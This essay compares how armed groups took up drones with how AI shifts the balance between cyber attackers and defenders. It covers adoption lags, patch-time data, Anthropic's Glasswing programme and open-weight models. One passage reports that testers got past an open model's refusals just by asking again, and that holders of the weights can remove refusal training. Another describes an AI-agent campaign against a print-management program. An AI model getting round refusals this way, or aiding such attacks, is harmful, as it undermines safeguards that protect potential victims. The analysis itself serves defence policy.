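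Islamic State West Africa Province has used attack drones far less than JNIM, even though two of its traits, trainers from an experienced parent organisation and a record of intensive fighting, should make it a strong candidate for an inversion. Six of the 16 drone incidents that ACLED had counted by March 2026 were only surveillance flights before ground assaults, according to The Guardian (2026).

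Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, has used drones since 2020, according to GNET. ADF Magazine reports that the group is working with the Houthis to develop its drones, and Dass cites a UN report that it is recruiting engineers. It has held territory for years and attacks constantly. Nearly every predictor that concerns the group itself therefore points to a large drone campaign, but al-Shabaab has not mounted one so far. When Somali forces intercepted two of its drones in February 2025, both were on reconnaissance.

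A group can adopt early and still not get ahead, as Hezbollah and Hamas did with drones. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, in CTC Sentinel (2025), trace both programmes to the period before consumer quadcopters. Hamas launched at least two drones at Israel in 2014, and Israeli forces shot down one over Ashdod and intercepted another over Ashkelon. Israel controlled the air, so air superiority alone doesn't leave a state unprepared. But Israel had used drones in its own operations since at least 1992 and had faced Hezbollah's since 2004, which gave it years to prepare before the groups could attack at scale.

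Turkey may be another state that kept its lead. It used armed drones against the PKK, a Kurdish insurgent group that carried out its first armed drone attack in August 2017. According to Chávez and Swed, the PKK attempted a dozen drone attacks in two weeks of March 2019, a higher rate than JNIM's 11 a month in 2026. But two weeks of attacks are not a sustained campaign, and attempts alone do not show that Turkey could not counter them.

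*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) offers wider evidence that states can benefit from moving first. In the 18 countries it studied, having an armed drone programme was associated with significantly less terrorism. One of its methods compares changes over time within each country while allowing for changes that affected every country in the same year. This method cannot fully separate the effect of drones from that of other measures introduced at the same time, such as new intelligence units. Less terrorism also does not mean that a state can stop small drones, since Iraq and Mali both used armed drones and still lost control of low-altitude airspace.

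A state's early lead in one kind of drone may encourage its opponents to get their own sooner. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage argue that being targeted by drones was one of the main reasons armed groups took them up. Hezbollah had reportedly intercepted video from Israeli surveillance drones by 1997, and used it that September to ambush Israeli commandos, killing 12.

Haiti is the clearest case of the reverse, in which a state adopted the technology faster than the armed groups it was fighting. In March 2025 a government task force, helped by foreign contractors, began using small drones carrying explosives to attack the gangs that controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The strikes killed hundreds of people within months, and the gangs had no comparable campaign. The calculation about air power would predict this, because Haiti had no combat aircraft and its existing weapons provided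 almost none of the benefit that small drones offered. The contractors also brought the skills, which spared the government most of the work of learning them.

Haiti is only one case, and a government with no aircraft may also be unusually desperate. Mexico, which has an air force, has installed 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border, according to Greater Belize Media. So a state with aircraft can buy defences in large numbers, but many cartel attacks take place far from that border, in states such as Michoacán.

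The table also omits Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian Islamist group whose specialised drone unit played a key role in the offensive that captured Damascus in December 2024. Dass says the unit carried out research and training for more than ten years. Syria's government had received a clear warning in October 2023, when drones carrying explosives killed more than 89 people at a military college graduation in Homs. If that was an inversion, the state fell before it could catch up, and a list of adoption lags excludes such cases because there is no lag to measure. But Syria's army was also collapsing for other reasons, so drones may have had little effect on the outcome.

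### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that cheap, ready-made drones have removed most of the barriers that once kept armed groups from using drones. It fits the theory and the rapid spread after 2018, and it explains why drug money and sponsorship are not necessary. Ties to other groups remain a good predictor of which groups try drones, particularly those that follow earlier adopters, but the West African and Somali cases count against using these ties to predict large campaigns. Organisational age should be set aside until someone tests it on drones.

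The claim that air superiority delays a state's purchase of small drones is plausible, and Myanmar and Haiti support it. But Israel shows that air superiority does not determine whether a state can defend itself. The better predictor of an inversion is a lack of working low-altitude defences at the many places a group can reach. Iraq's army, Myanmar's garrisons, Mali's bases and Colombia's police stations all lacked them. This explanation is partly circular because it is close to the definition of an inversion. It is still useful as a warning, since a government can count its undefended sites before an attack.

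Africa is a useful test because the balance between governments and armed groups is changing quickly there. In late 2025, allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* reported that governments with drones still had the advantage but predicted that it would narrow. Less than a year later, Allen concluded that easier access had given armed groups an advantage. The two judgements may partly concern different capabilities, since a government can lead in long-range strikes while its outposts have no protection from quadcopters.

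Somalia could show which of the remaining claims is right. Al-Shabaab has the ties, territory and intensity that studies of groups emphasise, while the government's ability to protect scattered outposts is doubtful. If weak defences and cheap equipment are the main causes, al-Shabaab should move from reconnaissance to regular bombing within the next few years. If it doesn't, Rossiter's explanation would gain support, because the group would have had the means and opportunity but not enough reason to change how it fights.

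## Does defensive AI outpace offensive AI?

In all five drone wars compared above, the state had far more money than the armed group but still fell behind for months or years. Many people who build AI expect a better result in cyber security. They accept that criminals and armed groups may gain at first, but think AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers.

Claims that defensive AI outpaces offensive AI are about the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper a technology makes attacking compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings writers have given the term, including the risk of war, the extent of damage and how much each side spends. The paper treats asking which side is ahead as less useful than working to shift the balance towards defence.

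### The case for the defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic expected such models to benefit defenders more than attackers once security had reached a new equilibrium, but said that attackers might gain in the short term and that the transition "may be tumultuous". The company's hopes grew over the next two months, from giving defenders "a durable advantage" at the launch to giving them "a permanent advantage" in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June.

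Anthropic sells the model, so it has a reason to be optimistic about defenders' prospects, but others are optimistic too. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Bobby Holley, chief technology officer of the Firefox browser, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Anthropic may have gained from the publicity, but predicts that defenders will have the advantage in the long term.

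People who think defensive AI will outpace offensive AI argue that banks, software companies and governments can spend more on AI than nearly any criminal gang. Defenders also own the systems under attack, so they can fix flaws in them, and each fix stops every attacker from using that flaw, including attackers nobody knows about. The companies that train the strongest models can also give defenders access first.

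The argument from spending is the weakest of these. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that some writers take high defensive spending as a sign that the balance favours offence, because defenders could spend less if attacking were hard. Saudi Arabia's air defences cost far more than the Houthis' drones for that reason.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people should make defence win, rather than predicting that it will. He wants to speed up technologies that protect, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, more than technologies that harm, an approach he calls defensive acceleration. He argues that in a world where attacking is easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. He therefore wants defences that ordinary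 people can run themselves, without relying on a central authority. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported that Matt Clifford, who co-led the first international AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". Clifford's start-up incubator launched a programme based on it.

### How the balance changes with investment

The long-run optimism has some theoretical support. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, or when better tools let both do more with the same money. In their model of software, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

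A × (N − D) / N

Neither A nor D can be larger than N. For a system with 10 flaws, where both sides always make the same effort, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each search software only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. But the number of flaws is limited, and a defender who keeps searching eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a thinly spread defending army leaves gaps and a large enough one fills them.

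By the same formula, a richer defender who always finds four times as many flaws as the attacker cuts the attacker's best result from 2.5 usable flaws to about 0.6. But the attacker still keeps gaining until the defender has found half of all the flaws, however large the difference in their budgets.

Not every kind of conflict reaches a point where growth on both sides starts to favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably favours the attacker more and more as both sides fire more. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If both fire 100, 20 get through. Defenders could reverse this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Saudi Arabia's trouble in 2026 fits this missile example better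 than the software one. For swarms of small drones, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible, but far from certain, that defenders could eventually fill the airspace with drones of their own.

### What the model leaves out

The model compares how much the two sides invest, but not when they invest it. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that it covers a single round, with all the investment made at once. They guessed that several rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but had not explored this in depth. The model therefore leaves out adoption lags, which were the main thing the drone wars showed.

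Under the same formula, if the attacker has adopted AI and finds five of the 10 flaws, while the defender still works by hand and finds one, the attacker can use 4.5 of them. That is nearly twice the worst result in the table, where the two sides were equal. If the attacker finds all 10 while the defender still finds only one, the figure is nine. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same point about companies with old systems and small security budgets. The scaling result helps them only if they invest in defence, and many may not.

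In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Real flaws stay dangerous until someone writes a patch to repair them and every user installs it. If both sides find all 10 flaws but the defender has fixed only two, the attacker can still use the other eight.

Attackers can also make the defenders' tools less effective. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a newer model of AI in cyber security, uses an "arms race ratio" to compare how much one more unit of attacking AI raises insecurity with how much one more unit of defending AI lowers it. A ratio below one favours the defender. When neither side has invested, the ratio depends only on how good the two kinds of tool are. Once defenders have invested, the ratio gains a second term because attackers' AI makes the defenders' existing tools less effective. This effect favours attackers more as the contest goes on, whereas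 the scaling model predicts the reverse at high investment. Neither model has been tested against measured attacks, so choosing between them is still a matter of judgement.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest that defenders could benefit sooner if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, because a defender's search would then cover more of what an attacker finds. There is some evidence of this overlap. Garrity (2026) writes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that several researchers now often report the same flaw separately. But overlap helps only defenders who fix the flaws they find. An attacker with a similar model probably knows about the ones left unrepaired.

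### What a lag costs

A simple example shows how a lag changes the result even if the optimists are right about the long run. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose cyberattacks do 100 units of harm a month. Attackers adopt AI, and harm rises to 150. Some months later defenders adopt AI too, which halves the harm to 75. AI has now helped defenders more than attackers, because monthly harm is 25 units below its original level. But each month of lag added 50 units, so defenders need two months to make up for every month they were late.

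If defenders lag by four months, about as long as Iraqi units took to copy the Islamic State's bombing drones, the extra harm is 200 units and recovery takes another eight months. With a 16-month lag, as in Myanmar, the extra harm is 800 units and recovery takes another 32 months. In the second case, the world would be worse off in total for the first four years after attackers adopted the technology, even though defence would be ahead in each of the last 32 months.

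The result depends heavily on how good the defenders' AI is:

| Cut in harm from defenders' AI | Harm per month afterwards | Months of recovery per month of lag |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 100 | Never recovers |
| 40% | 90 | 5 |
| 50% | 75 | 2 |
| 60% | 60 | 1.25 |

Defenders still benefit from adopting AI at any point, and the earlier the better, since in the main example their AI prevents 75 units a month from the day they adopt it.

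AI also keeps improving, so the cycle would repeat. Suppose attackers get a new generation of tools every 12 months and defenders take six months to respond each time. If each generation returns harm to 150 and each response cuts it to 75, harm averages 112.5 a month and defenders never recover their losses. If the defenders' gains last, the second generation raises harm only from 75 to 112.5, the response halves it to about 56, and defenders have made up their losses by the end of the second year.

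Whether defensive AI outpaces offensive AI depends largely on whether defensive gains accumulate. A repaired software flaw normally stays repaired, which supports the optimistic view. Jammers have been a less lasting defence, because armed groups in Mali, Myanmar and Colombia got round them with cable-controlled drones. Cyber security includes both kinds of defence. Attackers can get round software that recognises last year's attacks, but rewriting code to remove a whole class of errors brings a lasting gain.

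The example also assumes that savings in one month can offset losses in another, which is reasonable for stolen money but not for deaths or a fallen government. Buterin found a version of this objection the most convincing criticism of his own argument. It came from people worried about AI safety, who said defensive technology might work if the world had 50 years, but powerful AI might be only a few years away, so governments would also have to slow dangerous technology. Beyond legal liability, the strongest measure he would support is an ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give defenders time to prepare.

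### Where drones are a good guide

AI tools, like quadcopters, are cheap consumer products that keep improving no matter who uses them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get through a simulated attack on a company network. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt cost about $85 with each of two Anthropic Opus models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

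The victims can also resemble Myanmar's isolated garrisons. On 31 August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use around the world. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model and two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim's system in under four hours. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in the newsletter of the investment firm a16z, cites a count by the security company GreyNoise of 395 victims in 48 countries. Half of them were schools, which have no security team watching at night.

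Slow purchasing matters as much as it did in Colombia. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. If the faster pace held, a government that took a year to choose a security system would then face attackers whose tools could handle tasks nearly six times as long as when it began choosing.

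Cyber defenders are worse off than armies in that they cannot catch up by copying their attackers. A hospital can close the gap only with a defence that works. Police facing encrypted messages cannot catch up by copying either.

### Where drones mislead

Software defences are easier to distribute than drone jammers. A jammer protects one base, so an army with 300 bases needs 300 jammers and people trained to use them. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user overnight. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Most users got these fixes automatically, because browsers usually update themselves.

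AI companies run a central service, as Twitter and the criminal phone networks did, so they can also refuse customers, as Anthropic did when it banned accounts. But a banned attacker can buy access from an illegal reseller or switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can shut off.

The two differences therefore help defenders most where a single company writes the software, updates it automatically and can see who is using the AI, and least where volunteers maintain the software, each customer has to install the fix, and the attacker runs a downloaded model. The print-management attack belonged to the second group, and so do many of the systems in schools, clinics and town halls.

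### How fast defenders patch

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that defenders are working harder but still losing ground. Verizon, the American telecoms company, found in its 2026 annual study of data breaches that 31% of breaches began with software flaws, which overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Verizon says attackers' use of AI has cut the time defenders have to react to a known flaw from months to hours.

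CISA, the US cyber security agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, which organisations should fix first. IT Brew's *By the numbers*, a summary of Verizon's study, reports that the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and that the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The security company Eclypsium, citing the same study, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. If the rest were never fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably covers only those that were, and the typical flaw stayed open for longer.

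Defenders fixed 63.7 million individual instances of flaws before anyone exploited them, about 30% more than in 2024, according to Security Point Break (2026). But the total number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from roughly 17% to 12%. Some of the increase in instances may come from Verizon collecting data from more organisations. However, the number of flaws per organisation also rose, to 16, and that figure doesn't depend on how many organisations Verizon covers.

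A later study found a longer delay. The credit-rating agency Moody's put the median time to patch a known exploited flaw at 87 days, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). The median for flaws not known to be exploited was 107 days, so organisations gained only 20 days by prioritising the exploited ones. Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. The difference between its figure and Verizon's can't be read as a trend, because the two studies follow different organisations and may count unfixed flaws differently.

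All these figures predate Mythos Preview and the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, and Moody's warned that attack and repair times might both have changed since. Defenders now have better tools too, but whether they have become faster or slower is uncertain. Attackers have clearly become faster. Two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, leaked before a patch was ready, and Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to use them four days before the official disclosure. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who found that his own AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, which helps much less if a rumour is enough to find it.

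Faster patching does not help when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is available. According to *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues that organisations should assume an attacker will get in and concentrate on limiting the damage. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which the defender sets a budget first and the attacker reacts to it. The defender can pay to find flaws sooner or to respond to break-ins faster. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by putting all extra spending into response. Compared with a defender who can only improve at finding flaws, this cuts the expected time an attacker stays inside from 0.79 to 0.30 and the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. When attacks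 are twice as expensive, the defender does best by spending on both.

A quick response reduces the damage done in each month of lag but does not shorten the lag. A school that keeps separate copies of its records will lose a few days' work in an attack that destroys the records of a neighbouring school without copies. Keeping copies does not require buying any AI.

### A head start for defenders

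Early access is meant to shorten the lag by giving defenders a powerful model some months before attackers have anything like it, so that defenders can repair the flaws it finds in time. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

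Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated serious, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic pointed out that the projects were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

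In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. In September, Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger. Of 26,153 findings since the project began, 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Even the higher number is 1.6% of the findings.

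Anthropic acknowledges in the ledger that human review was the main cause of the delay. Someone normally checks a finding before the company reports it, although it has sent unchecked reports to some maintainers who asked for them. At the pace of the first five months, the remaining 23,400 or so findings would take about three and a half years to reach the ledger. Anthropic can hire more reviewers, though, and much of the backlog may not be urgent. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, says backlogs have also forced some programmes that take in bug reports to close, including that of cURL, a data-transfer tool used in a wide range of software.

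Companies that repair their own code, and so do not have to persuade a volunteer to look at a report, did far better. Firefox's 271 fixes are one example. Another is Claude Security, a product that uses Anthropic's publicly available models, whose customers patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. A head start is therefore most useful to organisations that already had staff and control of their software, and these are also the least likely to suffer the kind of lag seen in the drone wars.

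A head start shortens the lag by at most its own length. If defenders need 10 months to find, check and install repairs, and attackers get comparable tools six months after defenders do, the lag is still four months, and on the illustrative numbers above, recovery would take another eight. Without the head start, the lag would be 10 months and the recovery 20, so early access is worth having even when it does not eliminate the lag.

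The case for giving defenders early access to better AI models depends on those models being able to produce a defence, as they usually can for software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives biology as a possible exception. A very capable AI system for predicting proteins might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker system. Evidence that early access helps secure browsers therefore doesn't show that it would help against a disease.

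### Open-weight models

The length of the head start depends largely on open-weight models, because attackers can use them without anyone's permission. AISI found that the best of them in mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump.

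Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap with the leading American models. TechInformed reports that in government agencies' tests it reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

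Open models have advantages, some of them for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers at lower cost and without sending patients' data to another company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and no provider can withdraw it. The main danger is also that no one can withdraw it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and take the model back. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this just by asking again.

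Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had curbed the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Before release, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

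Leaving out the material therefore reduced the improvement by about a sixth, and the curbed model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A model that programs well can apparently work out much of what the material would have taught it. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on similar material. The measure is still better than a refusal that users can defeat by repeating the question, and Moonshot gave up little by adopting it. Like a drone maker reducing its product's range, it limits what the product can do but doesn't effectively prevent misuse.

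Delaying the publication of weights might achieve more than removing data. Organisations took a median of 43 days in one study and 87 in another to patch even the flaws that attackers were already using. If a developer gave software makers a model three months before publishing its weights, the software makers could fix many of the flaws the model could find, and customers would still get an open model.

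Such a delay would have to be voluntary or be required by the developer's own government. Britain and the United States cannot impose one on a company in Beijing, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Buterin has suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, a measure that would not depend on developers. Companies would then have a strong reason to patch faster, whichever model the attacker used. But the liability would fall hardest on the schools and clinics that are slowest to patch now, unless someone also paid for their repairs.
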